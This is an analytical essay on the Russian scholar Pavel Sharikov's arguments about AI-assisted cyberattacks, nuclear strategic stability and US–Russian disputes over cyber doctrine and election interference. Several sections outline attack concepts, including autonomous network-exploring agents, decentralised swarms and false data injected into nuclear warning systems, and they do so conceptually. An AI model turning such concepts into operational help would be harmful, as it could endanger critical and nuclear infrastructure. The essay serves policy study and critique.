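# Pavel Sharikov on AI, Cyberattack and US–Russian Strategic Stability

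## Pavel Sharikov's career and the terms of the debate

Pavel Sharikov, who also publishes as Pasha Sharikov, is a Russian political scientist who specialises in American politics, cybersecurity and US–Russian relations. Between 2013 and 2020 he argued, in English and in Russian, that cyberattacks were weakening the nuclear deterrence on which both countries rely. He also argued that the two governments would struggle to discuss the danger because they defined digital security differently. In October 2018 he extended the argument to artificial intelligence in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made threats.

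The essay is of interest partly because Sharikov was then working at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies (ISKRAN), a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He was explaining to American readers how military AI and cyber programmes, including their own, looked from Russia. Sharikov, who is not an engineer or a nuclear planner, trained in international relations and law and works mostly from strategy papers, official statements and other people's research.

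### Career

Sharikov earned his first degree, in international relations, in Moscow in 2005 and then spent three years as a graduate student at ISKRAN. He wrote his candidate's dissertation (the Russian counterpart of a PhD) on American cybersecurity policy. He told the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) in an interview, *Q & A with visiting cyber scholar Pasha Sharikov*, that he defended it in 2009. In 2012 he earned a degree in legal informatics, which combines law and information technology, from the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. *Pavel Sharikov*, a biography from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, also lists his 2015 book, *Information security in a multipolar world*. He has taught American politics at Moscow State University as an associate professor since 2015.

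Sharikov was a visiting fellow at the Maryland centre in 2005, at George Washington University in 2008, and at Maryland again in 2019–2020. During the last stay he told CISSM that much of the trouble between the United States and Russia came from misunderstandings about each other's domestic politics, and that cyber threats could be as serious as nuclear weapons had been in the Cold War.

The Institute of Europe, which like ISKRAN is part of the Academy, lists Sharikov as a leading researcher in its department of European integration studies and dates his ISKRAN post from 2011 to 2021. Many biographies still place him at ISKRAN. Two outdated examples are the Wilson Center's *Pavel Sharikov*, which lists him as a senior research fellow there, and *Pasha Sharikov*, an author page at the European Leadership Network, a think tank on European security, which lists him as head of ISKRAN's Center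 for Applied Research. His starting date at ISKRAN is less certain. The EastWest Institute has him working there from 2002, when he was still an undergraduate, and the Wilson Center from 2009.

Sharikov has served as an expert for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank whose board of trustees Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov chaired in 2017. Some of his writing stays close to the official Russian line. In a 2013 policy brief, he wrote that investigations had cleared Russian officials of the cyberattacks that NATO members blamed on Moscow, but he cited no such investigation, and failing to trace an attack to a government would not clear that government anyway. By 2018 he was much more critical. In an essay for the European Leadership Network, he wrote that the Russian political system had failed to adapt to the information age, and that Moscow answered each round of Western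 criticism with tighter controls at home, which isolated the country further. He is best read as an independent academic with establishment ties, whose factual claims about Russian conduct need separate checking.

### Main works

In order of date, the writings that bear on cyberattack, AI and US–Russian relations are these:

- April 2013: *Cybersecurity in Russian-U.S. Relations*, a Maryland policy brief with his clearest definitions of the American and Russian terms.
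- November 2013: *U.S.-Russia Relations in the Sphere of Information Security*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment on American policy since the Clinton years and Russian proposals at the UN.
- November 2014: *Russian-American Confrontation in the Age of the Internet*, a Carnegie commentary.
- 2015: the book *Information security in a multipolar world*.
- 2016: "Pre-emption is victory", an article with Greg Austin on nuclear instability in the *Nonproliferation Review*, online from August 2017.
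- May 2017: *Suggestions on Russia-U.S. Cooperation in Cybersecurity*, a policy brief with Bruce McConnell and Maria Smekalova.
- January 2018: *Understanding the Russian Approach to Information Security*, the essay for the European Leadership Network.
- October 2018: "Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons", the *Bulletin* essay.
- 2018: *Political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a survey of military and political uses of AI in a journal of the Higher School of Economics.
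- 2020: *Cyberthreats and Euro-Atlantic Security*, a chapter in a book under the editorship of Andrew Futter.
- September 2020: *Alternative Approaches to Information-Age Dilemmas Drive U.S. and Russian Arguments about Interference*, a Maryland working paper.
- June 2021: *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace*, a paper with Lauren Zabierek, Christie Lawrence and Miles Neumann on whether rules for cyberspace are possible.
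- 2023: "Contemporary cybersecurity", a chapter in *The Implications of Emerging Technologies in the Euro-Atlantic Space*.

Sharikov published a chapter on money in American presidential races in 2024. None of the titles from 2021 onwards is about AI, and Max Hoell and Sylvia Mishra wrote the 2023 book's chapter on AI and nuclear command and control. This doesn't show that Sharikov has dropped the subject, because the Institute of Europe credits him with more than 80 publications but names only three articles on its English page and refers readers to a Russian page for the rest.

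### Three nuclear terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Suppose two countries each keep part of their arsenal on submarines the other cannot find. A first strike by either would leave those submarines untouched and bring retaliation, so neither gains by striking first. Now suppose the countries have the same number of warheads but keep all their missiles in silos at known positions, with several accurate warheads on each missile. Whoever fires first might destroy most of the other's force. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

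Mutual assured destruction is deterrence that rests on each side's ability to destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. If, for example, each side had 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of the victim's, the remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker's largest cities, so attacking would make no sense. But if the attacker also had defences that stopped nine of every ten incoming warheads, only ten would get through, and a reckless leader might start to see such a war as survivable. This was the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

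The 100 surviving warheads deter nobody if no one can order their use. That ability depends on nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. In an alert, a satellite might detect the heat of a rocket engine, and computers on the ground work out where the missile is heading. Officers then judge whether the warning is real, a national leader decides whether to launch, and any launch order goes out in code to the submarines and silos. The system must get a valid order through even during an attack and prevent any launch without one, and these requirements conflict. A cyberattack could threaten both. Without touching a warhead, an intruder could block a genuine order by cutting the links, or corrupt the sensor data and make the officers believe in an attack that was not happening.

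### Cybersecurity and information security

American officials call this kind of intrusion a cybersecurity problem, while Russian officials usually speak of information security. Sharikov's argument about mutual misunderstanding starts from this difference in terms.

In the April 2013 brief Sharikov described the American idea as technological, aimed at keeping networks and devices safe from disruption, unauthorised access and other interference. The Russian idea includes this but also covers the content that passes through the network. He traced it partly to the philosopher Vladimir Vernadsky, who almost a century earlier had written of a "noosphere", a sphere of human knowledge around the Earth alongside the sphere of living things. He also pointed to Russia's information security doctrine of 2000, which deals with the interests of citizens, society and the state, including the free flow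 of information as well as social and moral stability. The doctrine does not contain the word "internet". Sharikov wrote that technology is one element of the Russian concept, and not necessarily the most important.

Suppose, for example, that a foreign website falsely reports that a large bank is about to freeze its customers' accounts, and people share the story until queues form at the cash machines. Nobody has stolen a password, altered a file or disabled a server. Under the American definition, there has been no breach of cybersecurity, because the network worked as designed. Under the Russian definition, this is a breach of information security, because harmful content has reached the population and disturbed public order, and the state has a duty to respond. If hackers had broken into a news agency to plant the same story, both governments would have seen a security problem, but the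 Americans would have focused on the break-in, while the Russians would also have worried about the story.

The two countries also disagree about remedies. Moscow's natural response to the bank story is to block the website. But the American cyberspace strategy of 2011, which Sharikov quotes, lists this as a danger because the way one country blocks a site can set off a much wider network failure. In a 2010 speech on internet freedom, the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had gone further and called those who disrupt the free flow of information a threat to the American economy, government and civil society. So a measure that Russian officials regard as protection can look to American officials like an attack. Sharikov was more troubled by another line in the speech, that an attack on one nation's networks "can be an attack on all". He thought it echoed Article 5 of the North Atlantic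 Treaty, the alliance's promise of collective defence.

Clinton's speech also shows that the contrast between an American focus on technology and a Russian focus on content is slightly oversimplified. Washington wanted content to circulate freely and treated that as a national interest. The distinction became even less clear after 2016. Sharikov's 2018 survey discusses the American indictment of people at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran political campaigns on social media. As in the bank story, much of the company's work involved putting misleading material on platforms that were working normally, yet American prosecutors brought charges. The two definitions are still useful for describing official vocabulary, but less useful for predicting what each government will treat as hostile.

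Sharikov's own account of the difference also changed between 2013 and 2018. In the Carnegie article of November 2013, he presented Russia as the country that saw the global network as a common good, to be protected by universal rules as the environment is. The rival approach, which he tied to the United States, made each state's information resources a matter of national sovereignty. In the 2018 European Leadership Network essay, he instead associated Russia with sovereignty, writing that its government feels responsible for "the information itself" and aims at the "nonproliferation" of foreign information among Russian citizens. The two accounts can just about be reconciled, though he was more candid in the later one about the purpose of state authority over information. Even in 2013 he noted that the Russian plan assumed that governments had working political control over their own "sector"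 of the network, so the universal rules would have confirmed each state's authority at home.

But it has its own flaw, because Sharikov explains the Western approach through net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and wrongly takes this to mean that "information is safe as long as technological infrastructure is safe". Net neutrality is a rule about fair access, and a neutral network can still be insecure. His broader claim, that Western governments concentrate on protecting infrastructure, holds without this argument.

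Other sources support the main contrast. Russian diplomats introduced the term "international information security" in 1998, and their 2011 draft convention included among the main threats psychological campaigns "carried out against the population of a State" to destabilise society. *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, a chapter from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, describes a presidential decree that renewed the policy in April 2021, and lists preventing foreign control over "national segments" of the internet among Russia's aims. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, likewise reports that the Kremlin tries to control both digital infrastructure and content. Its analysts also think Russia regards activity in cyberspace as part of an all-encompassing "information confrontation" between states, and uses cyber operations as a weapon in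 it. Sharikov's definitions leave this out. His 2013 brief presents information security almost entirely as defence, a matter of keeping the nation's knowledge and culture safe, so it would help an American reader understand Moscow's fear of foreign websites but would explain little about Washington's own concerns over Russia.

When Sharikov turned to AI in 2018, he separated effects on infrastructure from effects on people's thinking, as he had in his earlier work. His survey in the Higher School of Economics journal divides the uses of AI in foreign policy into military ones, which he links mainly to infrastructure, and political ones, which influence what people think. The political uses include China's social credit scheme and the targeting of voters with personal data. He judges such targeting too quickly, writing that it "worked perfectly" for Donald Trump in 2016 and soon afterwards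 conceding that its effect on the election is unclear. The military half of the survey draws heavily on a US Congressional Research Service report and covers intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber defence and autonomous weapons. Sharikov observes that in command and control, communication between people and machines now matters as much as communication between people. He thinks the most dangerous use of AI would be relying on machine-learned decisions in war, including at the strategic level.

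## How AI-assisted cyberattacks could weaken nuclear deterrence

Sharikov's argument about nuclear weapons predates his work on AI. *Pre-emption is victory* (Austin and Sharikov, 2016) examines cyberattacks that would stop an enemy's nuclear missiles before launch. Senior American officers had discussed such attacks, and Russia had come to regard American plans to disrupt its nuclear command and control as the main threat it faced at the strategic level of war. Austin and Sharikov found no equally developed concept on the Russian side, but they did see Russian interest in pre-emptive attack. They also thought Western strategists had good reason to believe that cyberspace favours the attacker. On this account, both sides had a reason to act early.

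In an invented example, each government expects to lose 100 cities if the other strikes first, and 60 if it strikes first itself, because its own attack would destroy some of the missiles aimed at it. A government that wants only to lose as few cities as possible should wait unless it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 per cent. If Washington acquires malware that it expects to hold most Russian missiles in their silos, it might expect to lose only 20 cities by striking first, and its threshold would drop to 20 per cent. Russia's expected losses do not change, but Russian leaders who learn of the malware must think an American attack more likely, which moves them closer to their own 60 per cent threshold. They may also worry that the malware will block a later launch, which gives them another reason to launch now.

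All of this can happen even if the malware doesn't work, because Washington's threshold depends on what it expects the malware to do, and Russia's fear depends on what it thinks Washington expects.

### The four elements of the threat

Sharikov's (2018) *Bulletin* essay, *Artificial intelligence, cyberattack, and nuclear weapons*, added AI to the argument and divided the threat into the source, means and target of an attack and the defence against it.

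Sharikov expected attacks to come most probably from the United States, China, Russia or their close allies, since only those three countries were reportedly developing serious military AI. His evidence about them is uneven. For the United States, he cited 592 Defense Department projects involving some form of AI. He described the Chinese programme as more tactical, with an interest in large swarms of drones. On Russia, he found little beyond an obscure entry in the Russian Military Encyclopedia, which he translated in an endnote. According to that entry, the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, already used AI for "decision-making support" and in expert systems. Expert systems apply rules taken from human specialists and are an older technology than the machine learning that worried Sharikov. The entry is still the closest the essay comes to evidence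 of AI being used near a nuclear decision, but he did not use it in his argument.

Sharikov's most specific forecasts are about the means of attack. One is an autonomous agent that explores a network, remembers what it finds and uses this to plan a route to its target. For example, it might notice that a maintenance laptop connects to an otherwise closed network every Tuesday, and wait for that connection to get in. Another is a decentralised swarm. Criminals often control botnets, which are large groups of hijacked computers, through a few central servers, and police can disable a botnet by seizing them. This would not work against a swarm whose members coordinate among themselves, because it has no central servers. Sharikov also predicted software that would repair its own flaws while finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's systems.

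Sharikov first considered attacks on civilian infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and air traffic systems. Private companies own much of it, and he expected it to be less secure than military networks. AI could help an attacker find the weakest installation or the moment when an attack would do the most harm. But he thought nuclear command and control was possibly the most worrying target.

Sharikov argued that defensive systems would have to learn too, because the attacking software would keep changing. He saw no clear line between attack and defence in this field. For example, a program that finds flaws in a system can help its owner repair them or help an enemy break in. He also doubted that the threat of retaliation could deter cyberattacks as it deters nuclear attacks.

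### False data in a warning system

The essay's gravest scenario has an attacker who is missing from Sharikov's list of likely sources. He reasoned that neither Moscow nor Washington would want to provoke a nuclear launch with false data, but that a third party might, and he gave Al Qaeda as an example. He never set the scenario out as a single sequence. Assembled from different parts of the essay, it has five steps:

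1. *A third party gets false data into a warning system.* Sharikov assumes this. He conceded that there was "no evidence that nuclear military facilities may be attacked by cyberweapons", and argued only that nobody should exclude the possibility.
2. *The data look like a real attack.* He assumes this too, and does not discuss what would happen if a satellite showed missiles and the radars did not.
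3. *Leaders have only minutes.* Sharikov wrote that a crisis decision must come "quickly" and gave no figure. The missing support is easy to supply, because a long-range missile needs only about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and detecting and assessing it uses up part of that.
4. *Automated advice favours escalation.* He stated that AI might choose escalation in a crisis, but offered no example and no explanation of why it would.
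5. *A launch follows.* He asserted that false data could provoke one. This assumes that nobody between the sensor and the president disbelieves the warning.

Sharikov better supported his claims about the background conditions. Cyberattack tools were becoming easier to get, their users were hard to identify, and the US and Russian militaries had lost many of the contacts that one side might have used to check an alarm with the other.

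If the five steps were independent and each had an even chance of succeeding, an attempt would end in a launch about 3 per cent of the time. The real chance of getting false data in is surely much lower than even. But the steps are not independent. When there is no crisis, an officer whose data shows incoming missiles has good reason to suspect the equipment, because nobody has any cause to attack. During a war or a severe crisis, the same data would be more believable, and leaders would already be under pressure. The scenario is much more dangerous as a way to worsen an existing crisis than as a way to start a nuclear war from nothing.

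Gaining access is the hardest part of a cyberattack on nuclear command and control. The political scientist Jon Lindsay thought that most nuclear-armed states had some ability to penetrate a rival's systems, but in *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* (2019) he wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". A terrorist group is therefore unlikely to manage it.

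*Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) warns that non-state groups may easily obtain malware for attacking space infrastructure, and that any state could take advantage of this. That suggests a better candidate for the third party: a government hiding behind hackers. Stefanovich, an analyst at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, agrees with Sharikov that attacks on nuclear command systems are the greatest threat, but says these systems are well protected, including against cyberattack. Forging a missile attack would also take far more capable malware than interrupting a satellite link.

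Nuclear warning systems can produce false alarms without a cyberattack. In 1983 the Soviet Oko satellite system reported an incoming American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the equipment had malfunctioned. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) to ask whether a future officer with an AI warning system would do the same. He worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments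 contradicted it.

These experiments partly fill a gap in Sharikov's fourth step. Even a machine with no leaning towards escalation could contribute to it if its users stop looking for mistakes. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and that adversaries or third parties might be able to fool it.

Sharikov takes the opposing case just as seriously. Armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them, so it is not obvious why any government would fully automate its warning system. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. AI might also help, because software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the danger to be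 greatest early on, while users overrate the technology. Later they may trust it too little, but with experience their trust should match its performance. Sharikov acknowledges the lack of empirical evidence for any of this.

Stefanovich likewise thinks that whether a technology is stabilising or destabilising depends heavily on how a country uses it. He applies this a little unevenly, crediting Russia's hypersonic missiles with a mostly stabilising effect so far while blaming American missile defences for setting off an arms race. But the point is a fair correction to Sharikov, who treated military AI almost entirely as a danger.

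### What players did with a cyberweapon

The incentive to strike early is easier to test than the false-data scenario, and a wargame has now provided some evidence about it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the milder crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the more serious one, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

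The teams differed only in their cyber capabilities and vulnerabilities. Some had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Others had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used the cyberweapon, graver crisis | Used nuclear weapons, graver crisis |
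|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberweapon and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none given | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none given | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the more serious crisis, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the cyberweapon. Vulnerability alone made players more careful. In teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the milder crisis and 48 per cent in the more serious one thought it had led to nuclear restraint. Some said this was because they doubted their own weapons would work.

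This supports half of what Austin and Sharikov argued. In the invented example above, the malware lowered Washington's threshold for attack and also pushed Russia towards firing first. The players showed only the first of these effects. They were also very confident in the cyberweapon, although the briefing described its effects as uncertain. In the graver crisis, a little over 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyberweapon still included one in their plans. Many teams combined it with counterforce attacks, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams that explicitly described a counterforce campaign in the graver crisis, 19 planned to use the cyberweapon together with other forces such as aircraft or commandos, and only four planned such a campaign without it.

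The result has limits. Nuclear use was so rare that the percentages in the last column are based on about ten teams. Seventy-one per cent of the players were American, only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, and no opponent responded to their moves. Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon stronger than a real one would probably be. The weapon also disabled launch orders rather than faking an attack, so the game doesn't test the false-data scenario.

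To protect themselves from the neighbour's cyberweapon, some vulnerable teams automated nuclear launch or gave lower commanders the authority to launch. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on its command system as well as for a nuclear attack. Under such an order, a hacker could set off retaliation by breaking into the command system, without having to forge a missile attack. Automation would also remove the person who, like Stanislav Petrov in 1983, could judge a missile warning to be false.

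Real governments might react in the same way. Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are less confident that they could retaliate after an attack. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be the most tempted, and he finds Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons consistent with its sense of conventional inferiority to the United States. If he is right, the fear that Austin and Sharikov reported in Moscow matters more because it might persuade Russia to automate its nuclear forces than because it might make Russia fire first.

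### Which networks are vulnerable

The damage a cyberattack could do also depends on how a state has built its nuclear network. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) compares networks with a few large hubs, such as data centres and command posts, to networks with many small hubs and several routes between them. Large hubs are efficient and easy to control, but losing one can cripple the whole network. She also considers whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

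A deliberate first strike is most tempting when a few large hubs serve only nuclear forces, because an attacker can be fairly sure of what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. If conventional forces use the same hubs, the main danger is inadvertent escalation. An attacker might disable a data centre to win a tank battle, and the victim might conclude that the attack was meant to blind it before a nuclear strike. A shared network with many small hubs is harder to cripple, but it is so complicated that accidents become the greater risk. Many small hubs used only for nuclear forces are the safest arrangement and the most expensive.

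Modern warning systems draw on many kinds of sensor, and software can compare them and discard a reading that doesn't fit, so an intruder trying to fake an attack at the sensors would probably need a separate way into several systems. But the data then flow into a small number of processing centres, and manipulation there could have a much wider effect. Schneider considers attacks on the data the most dangerous kind when she takes likelihood into account. An attack that cut off the command posts could be worse, but she thinks it is the least likely to succeed.

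But her path from bad data to nuclear use differs from Sharikov's. She worries less about one perfect forgery than about operators who discover some manipulation and stop trusting anything on their screens. Leaders might then put forces on alert and delegate the authority to launch, after which even a small malfunction could lead to an accident. She also observes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber problem. Her argument is theoretical and untested on a real nuclear network, but it requires fewer improbable events than Sharikov's and no terrorist group with extraordinary skills.

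### AI-found software flaws in 2026

Sharikov's forecast of flaw-finding software has held up much better than his nuclear scenario. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. The research group Epoch AI (2026) shows a large jump in newly reported flaws in about April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. By 27 July the US national database had logged 45,207 flaws for the year, roughly twice the 2025 rate according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

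Few of the software flaws found with AI assistance are known to have been used in attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. He compares this with 1.4 per cent for all flaws, but that figure is the number of flaws first seen in attacks during the half-year, including old ones, divided by the number newly published. Attackers did get faster, as the median delay between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at about 200.

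These figures cover only reported flaws. A military that used AI to find a way into a rival's network would keep it secret, so a low rate of known attacks is weak evidence about the operations Sharikov had in mind.

Developers have fixed software flaws much more slowly than AI has found them. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to search for flaws in critical software. It also keeps a public ledger of the flaws that it finds in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had been added since September. The true number of repairs is higher because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft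 and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Many of the findings are also unconfirmed, because by October Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates found by then.

The backlog of unrepaired flaws fits Sharikov's view that attack and defence are hard to separate in this field, since anyone else who finds a flaw before it is repaired can exploit it, and attackers can use AI to search. The backlog also makes his concern about civilian infrastructure more plausible. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because a third of the flaws first seen in attacks in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and governments do not publish the flaws in their nuclear systems.

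## American cyber strategy and the dispute over election interference

A government that finds foreign software in its networks may not be able to tell from the software whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. Officials have to judge this partly from what they know of the other country's strategy. In 2019 and 2020 Sharikov wrote mainly about such judgements, and he explained Russian fears to Americans better than he explained American strategy to Russians.

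### Cyber policy from Clinton to Trump

*Evolution of American Cyber Security Policies* (Sharikov, 2019), published in the Moscow journal *World Economy and International Relations*, compares four presidents by the threat each put first and the agency each put in charge. Bill Clinton's administration took up cybersecurity only in the late 1990s and focused mostly on crime against companies, so the FBI led. George W. Bush made cybersecurity part of the fight against terrorism and gave responsibility for it to the new Department of Homeland Security. His strategy was to prevent attacks, which required the government to collect a great deal of personal data, and the USA PATRIOT Act expanded its powers to do so.

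Barack Obama preferred international partnerships and tried to deter cyberattacks. Cyber Command, a new military organisation inside the command that controls American nuclear forces, became the main agency. Donald Trump's strategies gave more weight to offensive capabilities. Sharikov saw these as part of a new arms race, as the older arms control agreements were collapsing.

The comparison helps to explain why American policy looked inconsistent from Moscow, but it overstates the breaks between presidents. Sergei Sebekin of Irkutsk State University traces the official aim of deterring cyberattacks to Bush's 2003 strategy, not to Obama. Sebekin (2020), in *Постоянная вовлечённость в киберпространстве* ("Persistent engagement in cyberspace"), also shows that under Trump, Cyber Command still promised to support deterrence. Offensive operations also began before Trump. Stuxnet, the malware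 that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges and that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, dates from the Bush and Obama years.

Sharikov based a forecast on the difference between the parties. In *Information Threats and Arms Control* (2020), an essay for the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign policy forum, he predicted that a Democratic victory would reduce American interest in Russian interference and in offensive cyber capabilities. But in April 2021 Joe Biden's administration imposed sanctions on Russia, partly for interfering in the 2020 election, and the Pentagon kept the more aggressive doctrine that Cyber Command had adopted under Trump.

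### Two readings of persistent engagement

Cyber Command set out that doctrine, persistent engagement, in a strategy paper of March 2018. According to Sebekin, the doctrine responds to a weakness in deterrence. Threats of retaliation work, if at all, only against attacks serious enough to justify retaliation, and most cyber operations are less serious than that. No single theft of a weapons design is worth a war, but hundreds of them weaken the country that suffers them. Cyber Command therefore planned to act against its adversaries continuously, as close as possible to the source of their attacks and always below the level of armed conflict. A hacking group that has to rebuild its servers every month because the Americans keep disabling them has less time to hack.

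The Pentagon calls the associated practice "defend forward". It includes entering an adversary's networks to learn its plans and weaknesses, and disabling a suspicious server before anyone uses it for an attack.

In a Maryland working paper of September 2020, Sharikov treated persistent engagement as an American doctrine that was making the confrontation with Russia more dangerous. Two months later, in the Valdai essay, he described it as "a long-term information campaign conducted by the enemies of the US", mainly China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The Maryland reading is right. Cyber Command cited its adversaries' continuous campaigns as the reason for the doctrine, and the Valdai essay uses the doctrine's name for those campaigns.

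The mistake may have started with the word "persistent". Sharikov explained it through "advanced persistent threat", an American term for skilled hacking groups that keep returning to a target, and suggested "permanent unfriendly influence" as a wording for Russian readers. His next paragraph builds on the mistaken meaning, so the mistake is probably not just a translator's error in one clause. He infers that Washington regards cyberattacks as a mild form of aggression that needs no military response, and cites American indictments as a sign that the United States was seeking a legal solution rather than using force. Yet his Maryland paper mentions reports that an American cyber operation took the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll company, offline on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. Readers who relied on the Valdai essay would have missed what was new in American policy.

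Sharikov's claim that persistent engagement raises the risk of war is plausible, but he argued it too briefly. He wrote that it "obviously" makes open conflict more likely, and cited the American scholar Jason Healey, who observed that if adversaries do not back down, the theory has little to offer except more of the same. Healey's point is a reason to expect more operations, but these need not lead to war. Some American analysts Sebekin surveys expect constant contact to teach each side what the other will tolerate. No publicly known American cyber operation since 2018 has led to an armed clash with Russia, but Sharikov had a rare disaster in mind, and eight years without one cannot rule it out.

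Sharikov had a better argument at the start of the Maryland paper. A country may enter a rival's military networks just to learn about the rival's capabilities, but the rival may think it is preparing to attack and strike first. Persistent engagement makes this mistake more likely because it requires long-term access to foreign networks, and an intruder who can watch a server can often disable it too.

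Russian and American accounts of "hunt forward" operations already differ in this way. Cyber Command describes them as defensive work, in which its staff visit a partner country by invitation and search that country's networks for intruders. Selyanin (2024), in *U.S. vs. Russia*, uses the same name for offensive cyberattacks that he says the Americans carried out against Russia before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

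### How the argument about interference developed

Sharikov thought the quarrel over elections came from the same kind of misreading. He had already connected the two meanings of security with Russia's fear of interference in its sovereign affairs in his 2013 Maryland brief. He noted that under the Russian draft convention, states would promise not to use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

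In the 2014 Carnegie commentary, Sharikov also argued that more national regulation of the internet brings more international conflict, because each government follows its own legal traditions but the network crosses borders. He warned of a new Cold War and a "digital iron curtain." By 2020 he was using that phrase specifically for Russia's restrictions on its own citizens.

Elections became central in Sharikov's 2018 article *Информационный суверенитет и вмешательство во внутренние дела в российско-американских отношениях*, on information sovereignty and interference. He wrote that Russians and Americans mean fundamentally different things when they accuse each other of interference, and that what one country considers a lawful defence of its sovereignty looks like a threat to the other.

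In his 2020 Maryland paper, Sharikov turned these ideas into a causal argument. He argued that the United States leaves speech and most of its networks to citizens and companies because its political tradition is individualist, while the Russian government tries to control both because its tradition is collectivist. By 2019, Russian law required companies to store data in Russia and share users' personal data with the intelligence services, and it let officials block "fake" news without going to court.

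These policies leave the two countries vulnerable in different ways. American openness gives foreigners an easy route to voters. By Sharikov's figures, 90 per cent of American internet users had Facebook accounts in 2020, compared with 6 per cent of Russian users. The Russian government relies on television and has less influence over people who get their news elsewhere. In an August 2018 poll by Russia's Levada Center, 89 per cent of Russians aged 55 or over named television as a primary source of political news, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The figures for social networks were 9 and 48 per cent.

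So each government is sensitive about something that the other considers fairly normal. Suppose an American foundation pays for a website where Russians can report ballot-stuffing. Its staff think they are helping citizens hold an honest election, while Russian officials see foreign money helping the opposition discredit it. Sharikov argued that Russian officials see American campaigns as a free-for-all, and so don't understand why Americans regarded the leaks and troll accounts of 2016 as an attack on a sacred national institution.

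### Political culture or regime interest?

Sharikov's own cases suggest that culture is only part of the explanation. In 1996 American consultants helped Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign with polls, focus groups and negative advertising, and Yeltsin personally asked Clinton for financial aid. It is doubtful that the consultants saved the campaign, but Sharikov says Russian society seemed untroubled by their involvement. Russian officials also welcomed American money for electoral and legal reform.

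This changed within a few years. In March 1999 the Russian prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, turned his plane round over the Atlantic on the way to Washington because NATO had decided to bomb Yugoslavia. Mass protests then brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine in the "colour revolutions", and the Arab uprisings followed in 2011. In 2012, after protests against Putin's return to the presidency, Moscow stopped the US Agency for International Development's democracy programmes and passed a law on "foreign agents". Some Russians now see even the 1996 campaign differently. In *Вторжение* ("Invasion"), the political scientist Andrei Manoilo alleges American interference in Russian presidential campaigns from 1996 to 2018.

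In Sharikov's reading, Russia's information security doctrine of 2000 gave priority to individual interests, and its 2016 replacement gave priority to national ones. National culture does not change that quickly. He may well be right that the freedom of the 1990s resulted from the weakness of the Russian state, but then the state's power changed while the culture stayed the same.

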